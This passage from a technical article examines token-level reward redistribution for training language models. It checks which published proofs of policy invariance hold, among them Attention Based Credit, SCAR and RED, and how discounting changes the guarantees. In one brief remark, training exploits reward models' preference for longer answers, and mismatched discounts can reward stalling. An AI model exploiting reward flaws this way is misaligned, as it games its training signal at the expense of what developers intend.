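All redistributions have the same optimal policies, but some are easier to learn from. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution *optimal* for a given policy if, after any action, the remaining rewards sum to zero on average. An agent then learns how good an action is from that action's reward alone. They prove that this happens when each action's reward is its value minus the previous action's value, where an action's value is the average final score that follows it under the policy.

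If the policy makes both choices in the running example by coin flip, the average final score after "Yes" is 1.1, halfway between 1.0 and 1.2, so "Yes" gets a reward of 1.1. Stopping there then gets 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1, and adding "indeed" gets 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1. The end token after "indeed" gets 0 because the score is already certain. "No" gets 0.2, and its end token also gets 0. The rewards for the three responses add up to their final scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.2, and the average reward still to come after "Yes" is zero.

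Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, in general, such a redistribution can't be an ordinary reward function, because it depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. In text, however, the current state contains the previous state and the token that followed it, so the optimal redistribution is prefix-only and a case of potential-based shaping. After the first token, its potential is the policy's average final score from each unfinished text. The prefix-score difference has the same form but replaces that average with the reward model's output on a fragment, which may be a poor forecast of the final score.

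The averages change as the policy improves, so RUDDER changes its redistribution during training. The guarantee still holds because every version gives the same total reward for a given response, so switching between versions doesn't change any policy's expected return.

### Which guarantee covers more?

For prefix-only splits without discounting, the two guarantees cover the same cases, apart from the constant. Arjona-Medina and colleagues present shaping as a special case of redistribution, and they offer two ways to remove the constant so that the totals match exactly. One is to subtract the same number from every potential. Their formula for that number divides by 1 − γᵀ, where T is the episode length, so it fails when γ = 1. Without discounting, the subtraction doesn't change the shaping terms anyway.

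Their other method, which does work, is to add an extra state with a potential of zero before the real start. The reward for the step from that state to the prompt is the prompt's potential, which restores the missing amount. In the running example, one can add this 0.5 to the first token's reward, so that "Yes" gets its full prefix score of 0.8 and "No" gets 0.1. The totals are then 1.0, 1.2 and 0.2.

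Return equivalence also covers hindsight splits, but it guarantees less than the 1999 theorem. The theorem preserves the comparison between actions in every state, because shaping lowers the value of each action in a state by the same amount. Return equivalence preserves only comparisons between totals, and with a hindsight split, comparing actions in a state can give a different result from comparing totals.

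For example, suppose a hindsight split gives the tokens of "Yes, end" 0.5 and 0.5, gives those of "Yes, indeed, end" 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and leaves "No, end" unchanged. The two "Yes" responses still total 1.0 and 1.2, so the split is strictly return-equivalent to the sparse reward. The table compares it with the other rewards at the point where the model has written "Yes" and must choose between stopping and adding "indeed".

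| Reward | Still to come if the model stops | Still to come if it adds "indeed" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Prefix-score difference | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The new hindsight split | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Under the new split, a model that maximizes only the rewards still to come will stop after "Yes", although the longer reply has the higher total. This is because adding "indeed" also raises the reward for "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.9, and that increase isn't counted in the rewards still to come. The even split happens to favor the longer reply, but it overstates the difference by half.

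This conflict can't arise with an ordinary reward function, because nothing the model writes now can change the rewards of its earlier tokens. The action with the best remaining reward therefore also has the best total. Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly rely on this and credit each token only with its own reward and those of later tokens. For a hindsight split, crediting every token with the whole response's total would be safe, but all tokens would then receive the same credit and the split would serve no purpose.

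Arjona-Medina and colleagues are aware of the problem. They warn that an agent can't select actions directly with *look-ahead advice*, a form of shaping whose potential depends on the next action as well as the next state. They also consider several ways to build a redistribution from a model that predicts the final return. Two of these, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, trace a prediction back to the inputs that produced it and use information from later in the sequence. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer to take differences between successive predictions, partly because rewards that depend on later events tend to have high variance. The prefix-score difference is a version of this method, with the reward model as the predictor.

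### Potentials that depend on the history

Researchers outside language modelling have also used potentials that depend on more than the current state. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a potential that depends on how often the agent has taken each action. Its proof of policy invariance adds these counts to the state, which makes the potential a function of the enlarged state, and then applies the 1999 theorem. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) lets the potential depend on all the states visited so far, so that it can rise each time the agent reaches a subgoal that a person has named.

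For text, these extensions add nothing, since the state already includes the whole history. The final potential still matters because a response ends, whereas Okudo and Yamada's proof sums over infinitely many steps and so leaves no final potential. For example, a writer's subgoals might be to state an answer and then give a reason for it. If a finished response kept its potential, a response that reached both subgoals would get a larger bonus than one that reached neither, and the totals would no longer match the scores.

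Forbes, Gupta and colleagues go further and let the potential depend on anything at all, including earlier episodes of training. They prove that shaping preserves the optimal policies if one condition holds at every step. Without discounting, the condition is that the average of

(final potential) − (current potential)

must not depend on the action the agent is about to take. A prefix-only split with matching totals satisfies it, since its final potential is constant and its current potential is already settled. The hindsight split from the table violates it. After "Yes", its running sum is 0.5 if the model stops and 0.9 if it adds "indeed", so the current potential depends on the next token.

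Forbes and colleagues also observe that any reward is already a difference of potentials at every step but the last. Their potential is minus the sum of the remaining rewards, whereas the derivation for text used the sum of the past ones. Their potential is unknown until the episode ends, but this doesn't matter because the agent receives only the differences. Their fix takes back all bonuses at the last step, and for it they assume that no bonus depends on later actions.

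Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues call such bonuses "future-agnostic" in a longer paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). They also describe a method that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 for turning any ordinary reward function into shaping with potentials that depend on the agent's next action. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proved that this method doesn't preserve the optimal policy in general. The first action of an episode stays optimal, but later ones may not. The same thing happens to a model that follows the remaining rewards of the hindsight split in the table.

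The longer paper generalises the repair. A scheme can deduct each bonus at any time from the step where the agent receives it, all at once or in parts, as long as it deducts the whole bonus by the end of the episode. Forbes and colleagues prove that every such scheme preserves the optimal policies. They also state the converse, that all potential-based shaping that preserves the optimal policies can take this form, but this holds only up to a constant. Bonuses and their deductions add up to zero over an episode, whereas the shaping terms behind the prefix-score difference add up to −0.5 in the running example and also preserve the optimal policies. The proof of the converse excludes schemes that ever cancel a bonus completely at the step where the agent receives it, but a bonus received at the last step can only be cancelled there.

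A recent method for training conversational agents uses a potential that isn't a function of the conversation. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have two agents with private information agree on a plan, such as which of two colleagues will present to a client. Each scenario has two versions that need different plans, and the only reward comes at the end. After each turn, they ask the agent under training what plan it would record if the conversation stopped there. The potential is 0.25 if that plan fits the agent's own version of the scenario, and 0.35 if, in addition, both conversations have revealed the deciding fact and the plan from the parallel conversation would not fit.

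Since this potential depends on a sampled plan and a second conversation, the agent's own conversation doesn't determine it, and the original 1999 theorem doesn't apply. But Kang and colleagues set the potential to zero at the start and the end. If a turn raises it from 0 to 0.35 and it stays there until the final turn, the first of these turns receives 0.35 and the final turn gets the original reward minus 0.35. The conversation's total is unchanged, so return equivalence applies. The potential is also fixed before the agent writes its next turn, so the condition of Forbes and colleagues holds, and the agent can safely compare its options by the rewards still to come.

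## Do the published proofs for token rewards hold?

Four of the methods for splitting a score come with a proof that the optimal policy stays the same, and all four proofs cite the 1999 theorem. Only one of these methods, the prefix-score difference of Li and colleagues, is potential-based shaping, and its proof needs a small correction. Cao and colleagues try to find a potential but instead give a valid proof of something else. The proofs by Chan and colleagues and Koo and colleagues fail. Without discounting or a KL penalty, all four methods still keep the optimal policy, at least on the most likely reading of how Koo and colleagues assign their rewards.

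A reader can catch most of the faults by checking that the potential is a function of the text so far and that it ends at the same value for every response to a prompt.

### Attention weights as shares of the score

Most reward models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The weights, called *attention weights*, are never negative and add up to one. In Attention Based Credit, Chan and colleagues take the weights from the reward model's last layer, at the point where it produces the score, and rescale them so that the weights on the response's tokens add up to one. Each of these tokens then gets a share of the score equal to its rescaled weight. The method adds almost no computation, since the reward model computes the attention weights anyway.

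Write aₜ for the weight on the token at position t, and rₜ for the sparse reward. The new reward is

r̃ₜ = aₜ · R(x, y) + rₜ

Their Proposition 3.1 states that a policy that is optimal for this reward is also optimal for the sparse reward. By the 1999 theorem, they reason, it is enough to find a potential that rises by aₜ · R(x, y) at each token. They propose the score times the attention so far:

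Φ(sₜ) = R(x, y) · (a₀ + a₁ + … + aₜ₋₁)

Subtracting each value of Φ from the next does give aₜ · R(x, y), but both the score R(x, y) and the weights aₜ depend on the finished response. After "Yes" in the running example, the score could still be 1.0 or 1.2, so this Φ has no definite value there.

The paper's notation partly obscures the problem. Chan and colleagues define the score of an unfinished text as the score of the response that the current policy would write from there, which is a definite number if the policy always picks its most probable token. But when training samples a different token, subtracting one potential from the next no longer gives that token's share of the score. For example, if the policy would normally stop after "Yes", the potential there uses that response's score, 1.0. If the policy instead writes "indeed", the next potential uses 1.2, the score of a different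 response. A potential defined this way also changes with the policy, whereas the theorem compares policies under a single fixed reward.

The proposed potential also fails the other check. The weights add up to one, so Φ ends at R(x, y), which differs between responses. Chan and colleagues treat each finished text as its own absorbing state. The shaping term can then have the right form without meeting the condition that makes shaping safe, as with the 0.1 bonus for "indeed".

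The score in the added term can be replaced with any number Z(y) that depends on the finished response, and every step of the proof still holds for the potential Z(y) · (a₀ + … + aₜ₋₁). If Z(y) is 5 for "No, end" and 0 for the other two replies, the totals become 1.0, 1.2 and 5.2, and "No, end" is now the best reply. Because the proof also covers a reward that changes the best reply, it can't be what makes Attention Based Credit safe.

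The proposition is nevertheless true, because of what the rewards add up to. The table uses made-up attention weights.

| Reply | Attention weights | Shares added to the sparse reward | Total | Shares alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, end | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.3, 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Yes, indeed, end | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.24, 1.56 | 2.4 | 0.6, 0.24, 0.36 | 1.2 |
| No, end | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |

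The formula in the proposition pays every score twice, once in shares and once at the end. Doubling is a positive scaling, so the same policies stay optimal. (A KL penalty of fixed size would weigh half as much against a doubled score.)

In their experiments, Chan and colleagues hold the total constant. They use a mixture with a weight w between 0 and 1, which they write as β:

r̃ₜ = w · aₜ · R(x, y) + (1 − w) · rₜ

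The shares add up to w times the score and the sparse part adds the rest, so each response earns exactly its score. Chan and colleagues point this out, but it doesn't fit their proof. If the attention term were shaping, it would add the same amount to every response, and each total would be (1 − w) times the score plus a constant.

The mismatch shows at w = 1. They argue that the proposition survives mixing because a positive multiple of the original reward remains, and they exclude w = 1, where none of it does. In an appendix, they repeat that the proposition would not hold there. They also report that the average reward on film reviews rose steadily with w and may have peaked at w = 1, so their theory did not cover what looked like the best setting. Return equivalence does cover it, because the totals at w = 1 are still the original scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.2, and no policy's expected return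 changes.

This protection is weaker than the one they claimed. Attention Based Credit is a hindsight split, because the weight on "Yes" depends on what follows it. With the shares alone, a model that has written "Yes" receives another 0.7 if it stops but only 0.6 if it adds "indeed", although the longer reply has the higher total. With these weights, the remaining reward is still higher for stopping, the wrong choice, whenever w is above two thirds.

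### Explanations of the score

Koo and colleagues compute each token's share of the score with methods developed to explain a model's output. Such a method hides some of the tokens, records how the score changes, and produces a base value φ₀ and one number φᵢ for each token, whose sum approximates the score. Koo and colleagues call these methods *additive*, and they state in Proposition 1 that any additive method leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

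One of the methods, SHAP, uses the *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine the players joining in random order. Each player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins. Koo and colleagues illustrate it with the text "I like apples", which scores 2.1. They give invented scores for every version with some words masked:

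| Words left visible | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

Three words can be added in six orders. "I" comes first in two of them, adding 0.3 each time, and last in another two, adding 0.4 each time. In the remaining two orders it comes second, adding 0.4 after "like" and 0.1 after "apples". Its average contribution is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1)/6, or about 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples". The three values add up to 2.1, apart from rounding.

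The proof of Proposition 1 repeats Chan and colleagues' construction. Its potential is a weight times the running sum φ₁ + φ₂ + … up to the current token. Since the explanation method works on the finished response, the value of the token "I" depends on the words after it. The sum's final value also varies between responses, because it is near the score minus the base value.

The proof also starts from the claim that the running sum at each state approximately equals the reward for reaching that state. But the sparse reward for reaching an unfinished text is zero, while the running sum after "I like" is 0.94. Approximate equality is also too weak for a result about optimal policies. LIME, the other explanation method in the paper, fits a simple linear model to the scores of masked texts, and its numbers needn't add up to the score exactly. If their sum fell 0.3 short for "Yes, indeed, end"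 and was exact for the other replies, the total for "Yes, indeed, end" would drop from 1.2 to 0.9, below the 1.0 for "Yes, end".

Most of this turns out not to matter, because the proof concerns a reward that Koo and colleagues don't use. Before paying anything, they put the explanation values through a *softmax*, which replaces each φᵢ with

e^φᵢ / (e^φ₁ + e^φ₂ + … + e^φₙ)

These shares are positive, and each token's reward is its share of the score. The tokens in "I like apples" get shares of 0.21, 0.29 and 0.50, and so rewards of 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05. The total is 2.1 again, but only because softmax shares always add up to one. Applying softmax to random numbers would give the same total, so the guarantee doesn't depend on additivity, the property that the proposition relies on.

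The softmax also reverses the order of blame among tokens when the score is negative. Suppose the text had scored −2.1, with explanation values of −0.32, −0.62 and −1.17. "Apples", at −1.17, lowered the score most, but the softmax gives the smallest share to the lowest value, so "apples" receives only −0.41 while "I" receives −0.97. The token rewards still sum to −2.1, and the optimal policy is still preserved.

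That leaves the second term of their reward formula, Equation 4. In words, the formula is

w₁ × (token's share) × reward + w₂ × reward

where the two weights add up to one. Koo and colleagues write the same symbol for the reward in both terms. For the first term to spread anything, that symbol has to mean the whole score, available at every token. If it means the same thing in the second term, a response of n tokens collects the score n more times, and its total is (w₁ + n·w₂) times the score. At w₁ = 0.8 this multiplies the score of a two-token reply by 1.2 and the score of a three-token reply by 1.4. A three-token reply scoring 0.95 would then earn 1.33 and beat a two-token reply scoring 1.0, which would earn 1.2.

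The second term is more likely the ordinary sparse reward, given only at the end token. Koo and colleagues say they follow Chan and colleagues in distributing the score. They also attribute one unusually even spread of token rewards to a zero weight on the second term, which makes sense only if that term normally concentrates reward in one place. If so, the token rewards sum to w₁ + w₂ times the score, which is the score itself because the weights sum to 1. Return equivalence then covers the method, provided the softmax runs over the response's tokens and not the prompt's.

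Koo and colleagues search for good weights with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next weights to try. They run 25 trials, each of which continues training from the best model so far. As with the changing redistributions of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, varying the weights doesn't break the guarantee, because every choice of weights gives a response the same total reward.

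### A proof by totals

SCAR, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses Shapley values directly as rewards, without a softmax. The players can be single tokens, phrases or whole sentences, and the last token of each unit receives its Shapley value. Unlike attention weights, Shapley values can be negative. In one of their examples, a film review that continues from "While some scenes were", the method gives negative rewards to some words and positive rewards to others, while attention gives most of the credit to the final full stop.

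Theorem 3.1 in the paper states that the new reward and the original one have the same optimal policies. The proof begins with the 1999 theorem and announces that the difference between the two rewards has to be a difference of potentials. It then never names a potential. Instead, Cao and colleagues add up the difference over a whole response. If w is the weight on the Shapley rewards, the difference comes to

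w × (sum of the Shapley values) − w × score

Shapley values add up to the payoff of the full group, a property known as *efficiency*, so splitting a response's score over its tokens this way leaves the total unchanged.

This proof is sound, but it rests on the return-equivalence theorem of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, not on the 1999 theorem. Cao and colleagues still credit potential-based shaping in their conclusion. That label could mislead readers, because potential-based shaping has a stronger guarantee. It preserves the comparison between actions in every state, and SCAR doesn't guarantee this.

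No search for a potential could have succeeded, because SCAR is a hindsight split, in which a word's reward depends on the words after it. The "I like apples" scores show this if we also read them as the scores of shorter complete texts. "I" then gets 0.30 as the whole text, 0.35 in "I like" and 0.32 in "I like apples". When the units are phrases, even the position of a reward depends on later words, because Cao and colleagues use a parser to divide up the finished response.

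The efficiency property depends on the payoff of the empty group, because Shapley values add up to the full group's payoff minus the empty group's. Cao and colleagues define the empty group's payoff as zero, which makes the theorem correct. But a real reward model rarely outputs zero for an empty response, so the code has to enforce the definition. They score partial responses by replacing the missing units with blanks, and compute the values with the SHAP software package. SHAP ordinarily takes the model's output on fully masked text as its base value and divides up only the rest.

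If an implementation kept that base value, the token rewards would add up to the score minus the reward model's output on a blank response. That output would be another harmless constant if it depended only on the prompt, but a longer response has more blanks, and the reward model may score a long blank differently from a short one. Suppose it outputs 0.5 for two blanks and 0.8 for three. "Yes, end", which scores 1.0, would then total 0.5, and "Yes, indeed, end", which scores 1.2, would total 0.4, so their order would reverse. Adding the base value to the end token's reward would fix this. A programmer can detect the fault by checking whether the token rewards add up to the score.

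Exact Shapley values require a reward-model call for every subset of units, or 2ᴺ calls for N units. Both papers therefore use *Owen values*, which arrange the units in nested groups and include or exclude most groups as a whole, so the number of calls grows only with the square of N. Owen values don't equal Shapley values in general. Cao and colleagues call them an approximation, which is more accurate than Koo and colleagues' statement that the two are provably equal. The guarantee holds either way, because Owen values also have the efficiency property.

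### The prefix-score proofs

Li and colleagues' rewards do have a potential, and they give two arguments for invariance. One, which is correct, compares total rewards. Each response earns its score minus the prompt's prefix score, so they acknowledge that the new reward isn't return-equivalent to the old one. But the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, and they cite a result from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The result shows that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty.

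This statement seems inconsistent with others in the same paper. A paragraph earlier, Li and colleagues write that the token rewards add up to the original return, which is true only if the prompt's prefix score is zero. They also give two reasons for calling the rewards non-Markovian. One is that the rewards depend on the previous prefix, which is harmless in text. The other, given in the introduction, is that the rewards depend on the complete sequence, which cannot be true because their formula uses no later tokens.

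The reward model determines whether later tokens can affect a prefix's score. Li and colleagues get all the prefix scores from a single pass over the finished response, taking the output at each position. Their reward models come from language models that process text from left to right, so later tokens don't change the output at an earlier position. If a reward model used context from both sides, later tokens would affect earlier outputs, including the one at the end of the prompt. The amount missing from the total would then vary between responses, and both arguments would fail.

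Their other argument is that the prefix score serves as a potential. As stated, the argument makes no exception for finished responses, where the potential has to drop to zero, and the proof in their appendix doesn't address this. The proof starts from the equation Q′ = Q − Φ for the action values under shaping, citing the definition of shaping, and deduces that the advantages don't change. The deduction is valid, but without discounting, the equation holds only if the final potential is zero. If a finished response kept its prefix score, the action values would be 2Q − Φ instead.

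With the final potential set to zero, this part of the proof holds, and the method gets the full 1999 guarantee. The proof needs only one more line to be complete, showing that the token rewards equal the sparse reward plus the shaping term.

The appendix also argues that DPO implicitly performs this kind of redistribution, but the argument contains a mathematical error. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy over whole responses is the reference model's probability for each response multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Li and colleagues apply the same formula to single tokens, replacing the score with the token's own reward, which leaves out the rewards of all later tokens.

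In the running example, suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to stop or add "indeed" after "Yes". Stopping earns 0.2 and "indeed" earns 0.1, so the token formula makes stopping e (about 2.7) times as likely as adding "indeed". But the whole-response formula makes the longer reply e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the shorter one. The token formula also needs a rescaling factor, which is written as if it depended only on the prompt and the position. It also depends on the earlier tokens, so it doesn't cancel when two responses are compared. The invariance result still holds because it follows from the whole-response formula, where subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the rescaled probabilities unchanged.

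Li and colleagues also extend the split to training with two models, one scoring helpfulness and the other harm. They split each score separately and use half the difference between the two token rewards as the reward for each token. The prompt's two prefix scores contribute a constant, so the optimal policy is the same as when training on half the difference between the original scores.

In another experiment, they add random noise to every token's reward except the last and subtract the sum of the noise from the last token's reward. They scale the noise to the spread of token rewards across the whole response, so the noisy rewards are no longer prefix-only. Each response's total reward is unchanged, so return equivalence still covers them. In their tests, training on the noisy rewards still produced a better-scoring model than training on the sparse reward.

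### Rewards for turns of a conversation

Kang and colleagues apply the same idea to whole turns in a method they call Paired-Credit Policy Optimization (PaCPO), whose potential rates the plan that the agent would record after each turn. The reward at the end of the conversation is 0.8 if the two agents' recorded plans match and would work, plus 0.2 if a language model acting as judge finds that the conversation supports them. Writing rₜ for the original reward at turn t, the new reward is

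r′ₜ = rₜ + Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

with Φ fixed at zero before the first turn and after the last. In their worked example, potentials of 0, 0.25, 0.35 and 0 turn the rewards 0, 0, 1 into 0.25, 0.10, 0.65, which still add up to 1.

The proof is a single telescoping sum, and it is correct. It sets the final potential to zero, a step missing from the proof for Attention Based Credit. Without that step, a conversation that the judge faulted and scored 0.8 would total 1.15 if it ended with a potential of 0.35. It would beat a conversation that earned the full 1.0 but ended with a potential of 0 because its last tentative plan was wrong.

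Conversations with a partner also differ from single responses because the next state depends on the partner's reply, which the agent can't predict. The result still holds because the total stays the same for every possible conversation, and so does its average over the partner's replies. The result also holds when the potential is negative, as it is (−0.10) when the agent's plan fails in its own version of the scenario but the plan from the parallel conversation would have worked there.

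### Which guarantee covers which method

The table assumes no discounting and no KL penalty, and w is the weight on the token rewards.

| Method | Prefix-only or hindsight | Total paid for a response | What keeps the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Based Credit, added to the sparse reward | Hindsight | Twice the score | Positive scaling |
| Attention Based Credit, mixed with the sparse reward | Hindsight | The score, for every w from 0 to 1 | Return equivalence |
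| RED (prefix-score difference) | Prefix-only | The score minus w times the prompt's prefix score | The 1999 theorem |
| SCAR | Hindsight | The score, if an empty response counts as zero | Return equivalence |
| Softmax of explanation values | Hindsight | The score, if the second term goes to the end token only | Return equivalence |
| PaCPO (turns of a conversation) | Neither: uses the conversation so far, a sampled plan and a parallel conversation | The original reward | Return equivalence |

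## How does a discount factor below 1 change the guarantee?

The guarantee for Attention Based Credit, SCAR and the even split depends on totals that are plain sums, which are the same whenever each reward arrives. With γ below 1, moving part of the score to an earlier token gives that part more weight in the return, so two rules that assign the same total can give different returns.

### The same total, paid earlier

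Suppose a split gives the token at position t a share wₜ of the score, and the shares add up to 1. For a response of n tokens, the discounted returns are

split: R(x, y) · (w₀ + γw₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹wₙ₋₁)

sparse reward: R(x, y) · γⁿ⁻¹

If no share is negative, the bracket is never smaller than γⁿ⁻¹, and the two are equal only when the end token gets the whole score. The gap depends on the response's length and where its shares fall. It isn't a constant or a common multiple, so it doesn't cancel when we compare two responses.

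If γ = 0.8 in the running example, the second token's reward counts for 0.8 of its value and the third token's for 0.64. The last column adds the shaping term γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the sparse reward. The potential Φ is the prefix score, except that it is zero once the reply has ended.

| Reply | Score | Sparse reward | Even split | Plain prefix-score differences | Sparse reward plus discounted shaping |
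|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, end | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Yes, indeed, end | 1.2 | 0.768 | 0.976 | 0.572 | 0.268 |
| No, end | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | −0.32 | −0.34 |

Under the sparse reward, "Yes, end" is now the best reply, because the longer reply's extra 0.2 doesn't make up for the delay. The even split and the plain differences both rank "Yes, indeed, end" first, so neither is safe at this discount, although both were at γ = 1.

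Including the discount factor in the shaping term restores the sparse reward's ranking. The tokens of "Yes, end" earn 0.14 and 0.2, those of "Yes, indeed, end" earn 0.14, −0.08 and 0.3, and those of "No, end" earn −0.42 and 0.1. Each response's return equals its sparse return minus the prompt's potential of 0.5, as the 1999 theorem requires.

The sparse reward favours the shorter "Yes" reply whenever γ is below about 0.83, not only at 0.8. The even split favours it only below about 0.64, and the plain differences only below one third.

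### Changed need not mean worse

The reward model gave "Yes, indeed, end" the higher score, so the two unsafe splits match the undiscounted ranking and the sparse reward does not. The even split undoes some of the effect of discounting, which helps if a programmer set γ to 0.8 by accident but works against the developer's goal if 0.8 was chosen to get short answers.

A split can also rank replies differently from both the final score and the discounted sparse return. Suppose the prefix score after "Yes, indeed" were 1.5 and the finished reply scored only 0.95. The plain differences would be 0.3, 0.7 and −0.55, giving a discounted return of 0.3 + 0.56 − 0.352 = 0.508. This is higher than the 0.46 for "Yes, end", even though "Yes, end" has both the higher score (1.0 against 0.95) and the higher discounted sparse return (0.80 against 0.608). The reward model scored the fragment too high, and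 the correction comes a token later, so it is discounted more.

Discounting also makes the ranking of replies depend on the score's zero point, which reward-model training leaves arbitrary. Subtracting 0.3 from every score in the example changes no predicted preference, but the discounted sparse returns of the two "Yes" replies become 0.56 and 0.576, so the longer one now has the higher return. When scores are negative, discounting favors longer replies because delay shrinks the penalty. The implicit preference for shorter outputs that the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes to γ below 1 therefore holds only for positive scores.

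### How large is the effect at real lengths?

Even discount factors as close to 1 as 0.99 and 0.999 shrink the score considerably over a long response. The table gives the fraction of the score that remains after discounting in a 500-token response and, assuming positive scores, how many times higher a 1,000-token response must score to tie with it.

| γ | Sparse reward: fraction left | Even split: fraction left | Sparse reward: score needed to tie | Even split: score needed to tie |
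|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 61% | 79% | 1.65 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 20% | 152 times | 1.99 times |

With a discount factor of 0.99, splitting the score evenly over a 500-token response gives a discounted return about 30 times as large as the sparse reward, which gives the whole score at the last token. DeepSeek-R1 averages roughly 23,000 tokens per response on competition mathematics. At that length, even with a discount factor of 0.999, the discounted return is about a ten-billionth of the score for the sparse reward and about 4% of it for the even split.

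Some developers discount on purpose. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests that reasoning models may need it, because reward models score long answers slightly higher and training tends to exploit this. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained four instruction-tuned models on mathematics problems with and without discounting. On average, the models trained with discounting were as accurate as those trained without it and wrote shorter responses. In a further test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lower values of γ reliably shortened the responses but could reduce accuracy.

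An even split would weaken that pressure. If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the shortest correct answer still has the highest return, but by a smaller margin. At γ = 0.999, a correct 1,000-token answer returns 61% as much as a correct 500-token answer under the sparse reward and 80% as much under the even split. A split that put most of the score on early tokens in long answers could give them a higher return than short correct answers.

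If a split is computed after the response is complete, multiplying each token's share by γ raised to the number of tokens that follow it restores return equivalence. In the example, the even split of "Yes, indeed, end" changes from 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 to 0.256, 0.32, 0.4. Each reward is then 0.256 after discounting, and the three add up to 0.768, the same as the sparse return. The drawback is that early tokens in long responses get almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, the first of 500 tokens keeps 0.7% of its share.

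A prefix-only split can't use this repair, because the repair depends on the final length, which isn't available in advance. Instead, it can subtract each early reward from the end token's reward, after dividing the early reward by the discount between its token and the end. In "Yes, indeed, end", the reward of 0.4 at the first token leads to a deduction of 0.4/0.64 = 0.625, and the reward of 0.4 at the second leads to one of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The end token then gets 1.2 − 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.075, which again makes the return 0.768. Discounted shaping makes these deductions automatically, one step at a time.

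### Why the two discounts must match

The shaping term contains a discount of its own, and nothing in a program forces it to equal the one used in training. Write g for the discount in the shaping term and γ for the training discount. Then

gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (g − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is safe. The rest is an extra reward at every token before the last, proportional to the potential of the state the token leads to.

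Plain prefix-score differences correspond to g = 1. At γ = 0.8, the extra reward in the example is 0.2 times the next prefix score, or 0.16 for "Yes" and 0.18 for "indeed". After discounting, this adds 0.16 to the return of "Yes, end" and 0.304 to the return of "Yes, indeed, end". These amounts are the differences between the last two columns of the first table.

A constant potential shows the fault most clearly, since it contains no information about which tokens are good. If every unfinished text has potential c, each token before the last gets an extra reward of (g − γ)c. With g = 1, γ = 0.99 and c = 1, that is 0.01 per token. The discounted total is about 0.63 for a response of 101 tokens and 0.99 for one of 500, so the longer response gets more extra reward only because of its length.

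In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the same sum with the opposite sign to measure length. They give every token before the end a reward of −(1 − γ), so that L such tokens have a discounted return of −(1 − γᴸ), and train a model to predict that return for the remaining text. A mismatch can therefore add an unintended length reward or penalty to training.

The opposite mismatch is worse, because without discounting in training the shaping rewards never fade. With g = 0.99, γ = 1 and c = 1, each token before the last loses 0.01, so a 500-token response loses 4.99 in total, which could easily outweigh its score. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a deliberate penalty per token can teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem, and recommends discounting the return instead. If the potential is negative, the sign flips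 and the model gets more reward for continuing.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) gives an example in which an agent walks across a small grid to a goal, with a potential that rises from −1 at the start to zero at the goal. Both discounts are 0.99, so shaping doesn't change the optimal policy. But the agent gets a shaping reward of 0.01 for each step it spends at the starting distance, even if it only turns on the spot. Over the limit of 324 steps, these rewards add up to 3.24 before discounting.

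Training on the same rewards with γ = 1 would favour stalling. Reaching the goal in 20 steps would earn about 1.1 from shaping and 0.94 from the task, or roughly 2.0 in total. Standing still until time ran out would earn 3.24, and waiting for 304 steps before walking to the goal in the last 20 would earn about 4.2.

When the discounts do match, adding a constant c to the potential of every unfinished state is harmless, because it lowers the discounted return of every finished episode by exactly c, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward of c per step is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), except at the step that ends the episode. At γ = 1 the formula divides by zero, so no constant potential can produce a constant nonzero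 reward per token.

When training uses several discount factors at once, a shaping term has to use the discount factor of the reward it is added to. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), for example, gives each type of reward its own discount factor. A low one worked better for a penalty on repeated text because it tied the penalty to the offending tokens. For the correctness reward, a low one made the model quick to abandon approaches that didn't soon lead to an answer.

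### Which discount do the published methods use?

Three of the token-reward methods follow the usual practice of setting γ to 1 in their experiments, whatever their definitions allow.

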